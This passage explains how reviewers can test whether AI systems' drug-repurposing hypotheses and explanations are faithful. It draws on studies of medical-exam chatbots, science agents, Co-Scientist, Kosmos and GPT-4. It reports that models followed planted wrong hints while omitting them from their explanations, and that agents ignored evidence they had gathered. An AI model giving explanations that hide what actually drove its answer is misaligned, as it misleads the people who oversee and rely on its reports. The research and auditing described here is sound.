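*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then hid one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps.

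This tests whether the model needed the quoted fact, since the researchers edited the question and not the reasoning. The edit also left some of the facts in the question. In the published example, they hid the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still included the baby's several hospital stays with bacterial infections. An unchanged answer there is weak evidence that the model ignored the infections.

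Afolabi and colleagues also report that hiding text corrected a larger percentage of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones, and they take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the two groups differ greatly in size. ChatGPT gave 92 right answers and eight wrong ones. Hiding a passage spoiled about 5% of the right answers and corrected about 31% of the wrong ones, so it lost roughly 4.6 right answers and gained 2.5. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

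The experiment with hints gave a clearer result. The researchers added a line that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B".

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned using the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

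A program looked for set phrases to decide whether a model had mentioned the hint, so it may have missed subtler acknowledgements. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. Arranging the options as in Turpin's experiment had almost no effect on these newer models, so a model that is barely affected by one kind of influence may still be affected by another.

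In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator's instructions can act as a hint. For example, "Find evidence that D helps in this disease" reveals the expected answer; a more neutral instruction would be "Compare these 12 drugs." The reviewer should read the exact task that each agent received, because the agent's explanation may not mention the instruction that shaped it.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 patient questions from an online forum, on a scale of 1 to 5. The physicians gave the three models nearly equal scores for logical consistency, from 4.02 to 4.10, but their scores for medical accuracy ranged from 3.49 for Gemini to 4.03 for ChatGPT. Laypeople trusted ChatGPT and Claude about equally (3.98 and 3.91), although the physicians found Claude's answers less accurate and much less complete than ChatGPT's. The raters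 agreed only moderately with one another. They also did not see the experiments with hidden text and hints, so their ratings do not show whether a clinician would notice an unfaithful explanation or find it persuasive.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, deleted the clinical concepts that six models cited in their explanations of 150 exam questions. The answer changed in 23.3% of cases. It changed less often for models and questions where repeated runs agreed. Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a warning that a consistent answer may come from a stable shortcut. Part of this pattern could be noise, because a model that often changes its answer between runs will also tend to change it after a deletion.

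Their comparison between models is easier to interpret. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma-27B gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. If two systems rank the same drug first, a reviewer should compare their reasons before treating the agreement as confirmation.

### Evidence that agents gather but do not use

An agent may retrieve a result that counts against D and then ignore it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) use the term evidence non-uptake for cases where an agent gathers a result and proceeds without incorporating it. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of chemistry, materials science and circuit analysis. For a sample of the logs, they used a language model to label each hypothesis, test, result and change of mind, and to draw the connections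 between them. Evidence non-uptake appeared in 68% of the sampled logs, and agents revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26%.

The labels appear reliable. On 25 logs, the model's labels agreed with those of human annotators 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other. But the method can only detect that an agent used a result if the agent wrote it down, and an agent might take a result into account without mentioning it. Evidence non-uptake was most common (82%) in tasks with a set procedure, where many results need no response, and less common (60%) in tasks that required testing hypotheses. A single unused result may also be enough for a long log to count as non-uptake. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind current models.

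*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* offers a stricter test because its researchers built the systems under study and knew the correct answers. Seven models investigated networks of 20 invented genes, each network with a hidden fault. When experiments could distinguish the true fault from the alternatives, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those.

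The researchers then gave the models complete experimental records and two competing explanations. When they also supplied each explanation's predicted result for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, they chose correctly 51% to 74% of the time. A developer could use this by having the system write down, before it reads a study, what the study should find if D works and if it does not. The reviewer could then compare each prediction with the actual finding.

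### The same verdict with different citations

*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's verdict and its cited evidence change together when a faulty graphics chip returns wrong numbers without an error message. In the paper's framework, BioAgent-DF, an agent searches scientific abstracts, reads some of them, decides whether they support a claim, and cites sentences. The researchers compared runs using the correct search scores with runs using scores from a faulty chip, and kept the agent itself on healthy hardware.

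They tested 27 pairings of a faulty set of scores with a claim, using two small models. For three pairings with Qwen3.5-4B and four with Gemma 3 4B, the citations changed in all eight repeated batches while the verdict stayed the same. One claim concerned FoxO3a, a protein that reactive oxygen molecules activate when neurons die. With the correct scores, Gemma cited a sentence about oxygen molecules and the recycling of cell parts. With the faulty scores, it cited a sentence about how cells sense the size of microbes. Neither sentence supports the claim, but both runs returned the correct verdict that the literature supports it.

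The verdict evidently did not depend on the particular sentence the agent cited, but it did depend on having some text to read. When the researchers removed all titles and abstracts, every run that used the original instructions ended with a verdict of "not enough information". For drug D, a reviewer who finds an irrelevant citation therefore can't assume the agent read nothing relevant, and should look through the other documents in the log.

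These seven cases involve only two claims, and the researchers had selected pairings in which the faulty scores changed the search results. Without that selection, the faulty scores changed the citations in 5 of 382 comparisons, while repeating the run with correct scores changed them in 8 of 382. Without the second figure, a reader could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the chip.

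In another experiment, the evidence did determine the decision. Biomni, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, used predicted risks to decide which of 2,009 compounds needed a laboratory test for heart safety. Predictions from the more severely faulty chips changed a decision in 36 runs, and in all of them the agent had correctly applied the decision rule to the numbers it received. An agent seems to rely less on prior knowledge when it applies an explicit numerical rule than when it is asked to find a promising drug.

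### Objections to these tests

Removing one item at a time can make a model look less faithful than it is. If five sound animal studies support D, a careful scientist would not change the ranking because one was removed. Reasoning text is redundant in the same way. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that more than 90% of the steps in four models' solutions to mathematics problems could be removed individually without changing the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that changing a single step rarely changed the answer, because the model could recover it from other steps.

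In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models. On mathematics problems, Kimi-K2.5 was right 96% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly. The model therefore needed its reasoning, yet deleting any one sentence changed the answer in only 1.4% of cases. On medical questions, deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. That low rate alone doesn't show whether the model ignored its reasoning or had several reasons that were each sufficient.

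An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false, since no explanation lists every influence. Zaman and Srivastava make this argument against the tests with hints in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). When a hint was attributed to a professor, one model's measured faithfulness rose to almost 0.9 as they counted up to 16 sampled explanations for the same question, though two other models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference with two other kinds of hint.

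Even the favourable result is of limited use to someone who reads only one report. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Someone who read only one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time.

Faithfulness also varies widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models that anyone can download and found that they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A system that saves only the final explanation may therefore discard the text showing what influenced the answer.

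Prior knowledge can also be right when the data are wrong. In one test, Zhang and Li altered the data to move the activity of the gene RHO from rods to cones, two kinds of light-sensing cell. Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO data looked mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology, as a human expert might have done. If an agent rejects a surprising result about D and explains why, the reviewer can check the explanation. But most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned any conflict.

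### Rerunning the case for drug D

A reviewer with access to the system, or a developer working for one, can apply the same kind of test to D.

1. **Fix the evidence.** Save every document and database entry that the system used, and turn off live search. Otherwise, an agent may simply find the removed paper again. Start each run from the beginning with an empty memory. In the heart-safety experiment by Yi and colleagues, replacing a faulty file after the agent had read it corrected none of 39 changed decisions, whereas returning to the point before the agent read it and supplying correct values corrected all 39.
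2. **Measure ordinary variation.** Run the system several times with the evidence unchanged, and several more times with the documents in a different order and under new file names.
3. **Try it with no documents.** Ask for a ranking from the question alone. If D already comes first, the model's prior knowledge is enough to explain its place. This can't replace the later steps, because Zhang and Li's agents followed reversed evidence about as often on questions they could answer without data (62%) as on the others (57%).
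4. **Remove a key paper.** Take out Study R, the mouse study behind the animal link, along with any review that repeats its result. Then take out all the animal studies together, in case they are redundant.
5. **Reverse a finding.** Change the concentration of D that blocks half of P's activity from 0.5 µM to 50 µM, so that D binds a hundred times more weakly. Make the change everywhere the value appears, including abstracts and database entries. Write down beforehand that D should fall in the ranking.
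6. **Mask the names.** Replace the names of D and all its rivals with codes such as "Compound 7".

Masking a drug's name is difficult because an invented name that sounds like a drug could bring in new associations. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how models use parts of drug names such as "-cillin", the ending shared by penicillins. Replacing a name with a synonym is a milder test, which *ColdDDI* (2026) uses to check whether predicted drug interactions depend on the exact name. A model that links both names to the same drug should give nearly the same prediction under either, so this test can't remove the influence of what the model has learned about D.

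The rest of the evidence can also reveal the drug's identity. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025), researchers withheld a disease's name but listed details associated with it, and ChatGPT still recognised the disease. Chemical structures, trial names and unusual measurements could identify D in the same way. After masking, the reviewer should ask the model to name Compound 7, and if it answers correctly, the mask has failed.

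Suppose the system produces these rankings, with five runs of each version. The numbers are invented.

| Version | D's rank in five runs |
|---|---|
| Evidence unchanged | 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 |
| Documents reordered and renamed | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| No documents | 2, 1, 1, 4, 1 |
| Study R removed | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 |
| All animal studies removed | 2, 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| Binding result reversed | 6, 9, 5, 11, 7 |
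| Names masked | 4, 7, 5, 4, 8 |

With unchanged evidence, D's rank varies between 1 and 3, so a single rerun that put D third would not show that an edit had an effect. After the reversal, D's best rank is 5, worse than its worst rank with the original evidence. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, and only two of them separate the five best ranks from the five worst. If the edit had no effect, this separation would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time (2/252). The table compares six versions with the original, so if none of the edits had an effect, the chance of at least one such separation would be at most 5%.

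The binding evidence therefore helped determine D's rank, but the animal evidence apparently did not, since D stayed near the top without it. The system may give that link no weight, or the model may have learned the studies' findings during training. Removing the animal studies while masking the names could help show which explanation is right. Until that test is done, the reviewer should judge the animal studies directly and not treat D's first place as a sign that they contributed to its rank.

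D's lower rank under masking suggests that its name had raised its original rank. Some of that effect may be legitimate, because the name also gives the model access to real knowledge about D's safety or its history in other diseases. The reviewer could check whether anything in the documents explains why the drugs that moved ahead of D should rank below it. If nothing does, those drugs deserve a closer look as well.

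Five runs per version can reveal only large changes. If removing Study R usually moved D from first to second place, ordinary variation between runs would hide the effect. More runs would make it easier to detect, but would not show how the system handles other drugs. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about its own experiment, in which ten repetitions reduced the noise in the models' answers but added no information about the sample of 45 compounds. To assess the system as a whole, a hospital should repeat the test with many drugs.

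The 35 runs in the table would cost about $620, based on the $17.66 that Müller and colleagues paid for one run of their drug-discovery agent with its full database. That is reasonable before months of laboratory work, but too much to spend on every candidate on a long list. A reviewer with a smaller budget could run only the unchanged and reversed versions, for about $177. The tester should keep the edited documents out of the system's normal storage, because a false binding result left in shared memory could end up in the next real report.

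## Judging the drug hypothesis itself

If drug D passes every check so far, the reviewer knows that the system followed the literature, but the literature may be wrong about D or may not cover the question that matters.

Selective publication alone can make an ineffective drug look effective. If ten laboratories test such a drug in mice, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one sees a benefit is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If only that laboratory publishes, the trail will contain one real, correctly cited study and no sign of the others.

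A drug hypothesis can also test well when its evidence trail is poor. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose drug pairs against breast cancer cells, then tested them. The highest-scoring pair in the first round was itraconazole, an antifungal, and atenolol, a blood-pressure drug. GPT-4 had explained that itraconazole disrupts cell membranes, but it does this in fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make. A reviewer would have been right to reject this explanation, but rejecting the pair as well would have kept the round's highest-scoring pair from being tested.

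### What to look for outside the trail

*Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (Hazra and Anandaram, 2026), a review of the field, found that most studies focus much more on prediction scores than on mechanism, dose and safety. The table lists questions about these gaps and adds two more, about unpublished results and chance.

| What the trail tends to omit | Question for drug D | Where to look | Link at stake |
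|---|---|---|---|
| Negative and unpublished results | Has anyone already tried D, or another drug that blocks P, in this disease? | Trial registries, including terminated trials; conference abstracts; the manufacturer | All four |
| Evidence against the mechanism | Could blocking P do nothing, or do harm? | A separate search for the opposite claim; trials of other P blockers; people born with little P | Disease, animal |
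| Dose in the tissue | Does enough unbound D reach the tissue? | The drug label; studies that measured D in tissue | Dose |
| Toxicity | What happens at the dose the new use requires, for as long as patients would take it? | Phase I trials; label warnings; side-effect databases | Dose |
| Interactions | What else do these patients take? | The label; an interaction database; a pharmacist | Dose |
| A chance baseline | Would a random protein or drug look as good? | The original dataset, with random substitutes | Disease, binding |

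*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* acknowledges that Google's system relies on open-access papers and lacks access to negative results. One of Co-Scientist's proposals shows why a reviewer should search for such results. It suggested binimetinib, a melanoma drug, for acute myeloid leukaemia. In the laboratory, the drug was potent in all but one of the leukaemia cell lines tested, at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But binimetinib alone had shown limited efficacy in an earlier phase II trial of heavily pretreated patients with RAS mutations. Co-Scientist instead proposed using it as part of patients' first treatment.

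A trial registry can help with that version too. The National Cancer Institute's entry for a binimetinib trial in advanced leukaemias lists, among its main objectives, measuring the response of older patients with newly diagnosed, RAS-mutant disease. Before anyone plans a new trial, a reviewer should find out whether the investigators enrolled those patients and how they fared. If the entry has no results, the reviewer can ask the people named in it, who may know.

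In a proposed mechanism, the direction of the drug's effect on its target matters as much as the target's link to the disease. Hazra and Anandaram write that a credible candidate must change its target in the therapeutic direction, at an exposure patients can achieve, and in the relevant disease. Protein P might be overactive in the invented disease because the body is using it to limit the damage. The link between P and the disease would then be real, but blocking P would make patients worse.

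Software can help look for such evidence if it has a way to report it. SKiM-GPT (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025) reads abstracts about a drug, a gene and a disease and scores the hypothesis that joins them from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported). After a filter removed irrelevant abstracts, its median score pointed in the same direction as that of four experts on all 14 hypotheses. The experts each needed about 8.4 hours to read 159 abstracts, while the system took 14 minutes and cost $8.62. All four experts co-wrote the paper, and two of them had chosen the hypotheses, so outside experts might agree with the system less. SKiM-GPT also can't count negative results that appear only in the full text or were never published.

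The dose is already a problem for D, since 40 mg a day gives only about a ninth of the unbound concentration it needs. If the concentration rises in proportion to the dose, patients would need about 370 mg a day. Few drugs can be tolerated at nine times their usual dose. In *A phase 1 dose-escalation and expansion study of binimetinib (MEK162)*, researchers found a maximum tolerated dose of 60 mg twice a day, then lowered the starting dose to 45 mg because of eye toxicity and the need for dose changes. A new use that needed nine times the usual dose of binimetinib would not be feasible.

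Toxicity can appear in the same experiment that makes a drug look promising. Co-Scientist also proposed KIRA6 for leukaemia. Co-Scientist's developers highlight an 18-fold difference between the most sensitive leukaemia cells and a non-leukaemia control, but the results in the other cell lines are less encouraging.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halves viability |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
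| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

In two of the four leukaemia lines, halving viability took a concentration five to ten times higher than in the control cells. KIRA6 might suit a subtype that resembles KG-1a, but a report that gave only the 18-fold figure would suggest a much broader use.

Interactions depend on the patients as well as the drug. Co-Scientist proposed binimetinib for frail, heavily pretreated patients because the body clears it by a route that avoids a common interaction with azole antifungals. That interaction complicates the use of other targeted leukaemia drugs. This reasoning answers the checklist's question about interactions well, but it doesn't make up for the earlier trial's finding of limited efficacy in heavily pretreated patients.

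### Comparison with random genes

In an audit by its developers, 79.4% of Kosmos's statements were accurate. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who were not part of that team, tested three whole hypotheses that Kosmos had generated in radiation biology. They compared each with a null model, which shows what the same analysis would give if the genes Kosmos named had no special relevance.

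1. Calculate the result for the genes that Kosmos named.
2. Pick the same number of genes at random from the same dataset and calculate the result again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often random genes do at least as well. This share is the empirical p-value, and below 5% the result counts as better than chance.

| Proposal | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well |
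|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts how far radiation represses a group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict relapse of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% |
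| The same twelve genes, by size of effect | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

**The false hypothesis.** Kosmos proposed that cells whose DNA-damage genes were more active before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that coordinates the response to damage. This is plausible because damage signals activate p53. Nusrat and Nusrat compared the average activity of five damage genes before irradiation with the average rise in nine p53 target genes six hours after it. The correlation was weak and negative, and three-quarters of random gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong.

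"False" may still be too strong, because data from only four cell lines could not have refuted Kosmos's claim, even though they gave no grounds for it. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of these (75%) give a rank correlation of 0.40 or more in either direction. Even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 (8%), so no result from four lines could be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary rank test.

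**The supported hypothesis.** Kosmos proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation would predict the response of breast cancer cells. The auditors took the 250 genes whose response varied most between the cell lines, sorted them into three clusters, and averaged the response within the most repressed cluster and the most activated one. OGT predicted the response no better than many random genes. CDO1, which radiation researchers don't usually consider, predicted it better than all but 0.39% of random genes.

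The strength of the CDO1 result depends on how Kosmos chose the gene. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 78 would do as well as CDO1. If Kosmos had searched all 20,000 for a strong correlation, it would have been bound to find one of those 78, and checking the gene in the same data would prove little. If it chose CDO1 mainly from the literature on metabolism and stress, the result is much stronger. Nusrat and Nusrat think the literature may have guided the choice. The search log could help show whether it did.

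**The uncertain hypothesis.** The prostate signature scores a patient's tumour by averaging the activity of 12 genes. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapsed first, so guessing gives 0.5. The signature's concordance of 0.613 was modestly useful and beat that of more than 98% of random signatures. Its hazard ratio was 2.46, meaning the relapse rate was about two and a half times as high for each extra point on the score. Most readers would find the conventional p-value of 0.007 convincing, yet 37.4% of random signatures had an effect at least as large.

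The two measures may disagree partly because the hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score. A random signature that barely varies between patients can have a large effect per point. Concordance doesn't have this problem because it depends only on how the score ranks patients. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the signature largely reflects how fast the tumour cells divide, which many sets of genes would capture.

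The number of tests also matters. The table contains five, so a simple correction multiplies each p-value by five. CDO1's p-value would rise to about 2% and still pass, but the p-value for the signature's concordance would rise to 8% and fail. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system that records every test its agent attempts, including those that gave no support, and corrects for all of them. Without such a record, a reviewer can't tell whether a result with a p-value of 1% came from one attempt or a hundred.

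Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that random picks are an imperfect comparison, because genes in the same pathway are not independent, and that they reused the data Kosmos had analysed. A new dataset is a better test. *OpenScientist* (2026), for example, checked its hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in an outside group of patients as well as against randomized controls. Neither kind of check can establish cause and effect.

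The same comparison would work for D's link to the disease. Suppose P is 60% more active in samples from patients than in healthy tissue. The reviewer could ask an analyst how many other proteins rise as much. If 20% do, perhaps because the tissue is inflamed, the finding gives little reason to choose P over hundreds of other targets. Simple baselines can also reveal weaknesses across a whole field. According to FAU's *Paper published in Nature Communications*, an announcement about the evaluation tool DrEval, researchers published over 100 papers in 2025 on models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. The tool's developers found no models that worked under rigorous evaluation, and simple baselines did better.

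### Liver fibrosis and Google's AI co-scientist

A laboratory experiment can test a hypothesis more directly than a new analysis of old data. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist (then called AI co-scientist) for testable ideas about epigenomic changes in liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. Epigenomic changes alter how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist proposed inhibitors of three proteins that control such changes (HDAC, DNMT1 and BRD4) and recommended methods for studying how the drugs worked.

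Humans contributed substantially to the study's drug hypotheses. Gary Peltz, who led the study, said in PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the team had used a single, carefully prepared prompt that already named the area of research. For comparison, Peltz chose two other epigenomic targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, from the literature.

The team tested the drugs in organoids, small clusters of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. On day 13, they added TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring, either alone or with a drug. Cells that produce collagen, the main material of scar tissue, glowed under the microscope, so the team could follow the scarring over the following days. They also counted cell nuclei to check whether a drug was merely killing the cells.

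| Target | Chosen by | Result in the organoids |
|---|---|---|
| HDAC (vorinostat) | Co-Scientist | Blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| BRD4 (three drugs) | Co-Scientist | All three blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction in fibrosis; toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction in fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction in fibrosis |

Two of Co-Scientist's three drug classes worked, and neither of Peltz's two choices did. This is a good result for Co-Scientist but weak evidence that it chooses better than an expert. If the five choices had been assigned at random, three to Co-Scientist and two to Peltz, Co-Scientist would have received both successful ones 30% of the time.

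Vorinostat attracted the most attention because it is already an approved cancer drug. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that it blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. The 91% refers to changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA, not to scarring itself. A BRD4 inhibitor reduced those changes by only 43% and still blocked fibrosis, so the percentage is a poor guide to how well a drug prevents scars.

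Earlier studies had found that vorinostat reduced fibrosis in rodents and reduced activity in the liver cells that turn into scar-producing ones, so the hypothesis was not entirely new either. Its success in the organoids adds evidence from human cells. EZH2 inhibitors had also reduced fibrosis in two mouse models but failed in the organoids. Either the mouse results don't carry over to people, or the organoids lack something the drugs need.

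Unlike earlier cell models, organoids of this kind contain several types of human liver cell and form thick collagen fibres. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a drug stops human cells from producing scar tissue, and at what concentration it harms the cells. These tests can't show whether a patient's liver would receive that concentration, or how years of treatment would affect other organs. The organoids also lack immune cells, which matter in many liver diseases.

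The experiments are also limited because the team added each drug at the same time as TGFβ. This tested prevention, as in the invented mouse study of D, but most patients who need treatment already have scars. Guan and colleagues also report that the drugs promoted liver regeneration, but again in organoids that received the drug from the start of the injury.

The organoid measurements that established vorinostat's effect ended on day 25, but trials in patients take far longer. Houston Methodist's *New drug shows first evidence of reversing cirrhosis in metabolic liver disease* describes a trial of efruxifermin in which patients had repeated liver biopsies. The drug narrowly missed the trial's main goal at 36 weeks, but fibrosis had regressed significantly by week 96.

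Vorinostat would also have to compete with other treatments. UC San Diego Health (2026) reported in July that the diabetes and obesity drug semaglutide may reduce scarring in patients with advanced fatty liver disease, including some with early cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's May 2026 account describes only laboratory results for vorinostat and mentions no trial in patients with fibrosis. The present evidence justifies a further laboratory or animal study but not off-label use.

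### Drug pairs against breast cancer cells

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with one language model, GPT-4, and no agents. They asked it for new pairs of affordable drugs that would harm MCF7, a standard line of breast cancer cells, but spare MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all made up of drugs for other diseases. The team found none of the pairs in the cancer literature.

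The score measured how much a pair's effect exceeded that of the better of its two drugs alone. GPT-4 also chose the controls, two pairs of cancer drugs expected to work and two pairs of ordinary medicines expected not to.

| Pair | Role | Score in cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole and atenolol | Hypothesis | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin and disulfiram | Hypothesis | 3.29 |
| Dipyridamole and mebendazole | Hypothesis | 2.49 |
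| Doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 |
| Fulvestrant and palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 |
| Allopurinol and omeprazole | Negative control | −3.85 |
| Diphenhydramine and cetirizine | Negative control | −9.25 |

Three of the 12 pairs beat both positive controls, and five had a positive score. The team then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four new pairs also had a positive score.

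The positive controls were a weak benchmark. Fulvestrant and palbociclib are used to treat breast cancer, but together they scored below zero, so a high score in this test evidently isn't the same as clinical value. More seriously, the team tested no randomly chosen pairs. If 10% of random pairs scored above zero, five or more successes in 12 would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time, but if 30% did, it would happen 28% of the time. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the true one, so we can't conclude from the hit rate that GPT-4 chose better than random selection would.

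Retesting gave mixed support. Three pairs from the first round kept their positive scores. One of them, disulfiram and hydroxychloroquine, had seemed to work better together in cancer cells than in the other cells, but the retest showed the reverse. The team did not retest itraconazole and atenolol, the pair with the top score in the first round, so that score is still a single result.

The results also depend on concentration. At up to 25 µM, 12 of the 18 proposed drugs harmed the cancer cells and 11 harmed the non-cancerous ones. When the team left out the highest concentration, which they describe as quite high, the counts fell to 6 and 8, so more of the drugs harmed the cells they were supposed to spare than harmed the cancer cells. The published evidence for these pairs appears to be limited to cell experiments, with no later trial in patients.

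GPT-4 used the same incorrect claim about cell membranes to justify a second pair, itraconazole with the diabetes drug acarbose, which scored −1.36. The two pairs' results went in opposite directions, so the explanation did not help distinguish the better pair from the worse one.

### Whether a good result needs a good explanation

Some researchers would see little harm in this. Feala argues in *The closed-loop manifesto* that "understanding is overrated" in complex systems and that people undervalue fast feedback from experiments. Ross King, who led the breast cancer study, takes a related view of language models' errors. In the University of Cambridge's statement on the study, King describes supervised models as a way to explore paths scientists had not thought of, and the statement notes that false outputs can be useful if they lead to ideas worth testing.

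A good argument for this position is that medicine has long used drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, and a drug that works helps the patient whether or not anyone can explain it. Explanations are also a weak substitute for tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, concludes that a claim is substantially more trustworthy when an independent test has confirmed it than when only another agent has. Nine of the surveyed systems completed the full cycle from hypothesis to test and back, but outside physical experiments confirmed the results of only one, a materials-science system that predates language models.

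On the opposing side, *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) points out that language models will propose more experiments than a laboratory can run, so the hard part is deciding which experiments would be informative and when to stop.

Whether expert review helps depends partly on how many drugs a laboratory can afford to test. Suppose a system proposes 200 drugs, eight of which would work in the laboratory, and there is money to test five. Picking five at random gives a 19% chance of finding at least one that works. Now suppose experts first read the rationales and discard three-quarters of the bad candidates, but also two of the eight good ones. Six good drugs remain among 54, and the chance rises to 46%. If the laboratory could cheaply test all 200, however, it would do better without the review, which would make it miss two good drugs.

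The benefit depends on whether experts can recognise a bad candidate from its rationale, and the studies here give little evidence of how well they can. Peltz had sound reasons for both of his targets, and both failed. A study could settle the question by having experts accept or reject proposals based on their rationales, then testing the accepted ones and some of the rejected ones. Google's leukaemia study came close to this design. Oncologists selected five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30, and three of the five inhibited the cells, but nobody tested the other 25 for comparison.

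Researchers can also use a rationale after selection, to decide which dose to try, which patients to include and what to measure. A successful cell experiment without a rationale leaves those questions open. If itraconazole and atenolol do work together, nobody yet knows why, so nobody can predict which tumours would respond.

A laboratory with an automated cell screen can still test some candidates with weak explanations, and some random ones as a baseline. Before a trial, though, someone should be able to explain why the drug ought to work and state what result would prove the explanation wrong.

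### Linking results to the hypothesis

After the breast cancer experiments, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for further ideas. One of its three suggestions was quinacrine with celecoxib, a combination it had already proposed in the first round, where it scored −2.21. The researchers noticed the repetition. In a system that runs hundreds of experiments, a repeat like this might go unnoticed, and the laboratory would test the failed combination again.

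In August 2026, Zitnik, the paper's first author, Ada Fang, and three others proposed a division of labour to prevent this. Scientists would choose which experiments to run, while the AI would keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it and review hypotheses as results come in.

For D, such an entry might look like this invented example.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | D for the invented disease, version 1, from run 417 |
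| Link tested | Dose link |
| Prediction, saved before the experiment | At 40 mg a day, unbound D in the tissue reaches at least 0.5 µM |
| Experiment | Tissue samples from eight patients with the disease who already take D for its approved use |
| Control | Samples with a known amount of D gave the right reading |
| Result | 0.03 to 0.08 µM |
| Effect on the hypothesis | Contradicts the dose link at 40 mg a day |
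| Still open | The binding, disease and animal links; higher doses |

The system should save the prediction before the result comes in, because almost any result can look like partial support afterwards. The control shows whether the drug is missing from the tissue or the measurement failed. The system should also apply the result only to the link it tests. These samples are evidence against the dose link, but they don't test whether D blocks P, so another drug that blocks P and reaches the tissue more easily should move up the list.

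Many experiments test several links together. If D fails to help mice, perhaps too little of it reached the tissue, or perhaps blocking P does no good. Measuring P's activity in the same mice would distinguish these explanations. In the phase 1 study of binimetinib, for example, skin samples showed that the drug was inhibiting its target. Without such a measurement, the record should state that the hypothesis failed and that the link responsible is unknown.

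*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets two requirements for such records besides provenance. Compared results must come from the same task and measure, unless someone declares the difference. The strength of a conclusion must also match the test, so an organoid experiment can support "prevents scarring in organoids" but not "treats fibrosis".

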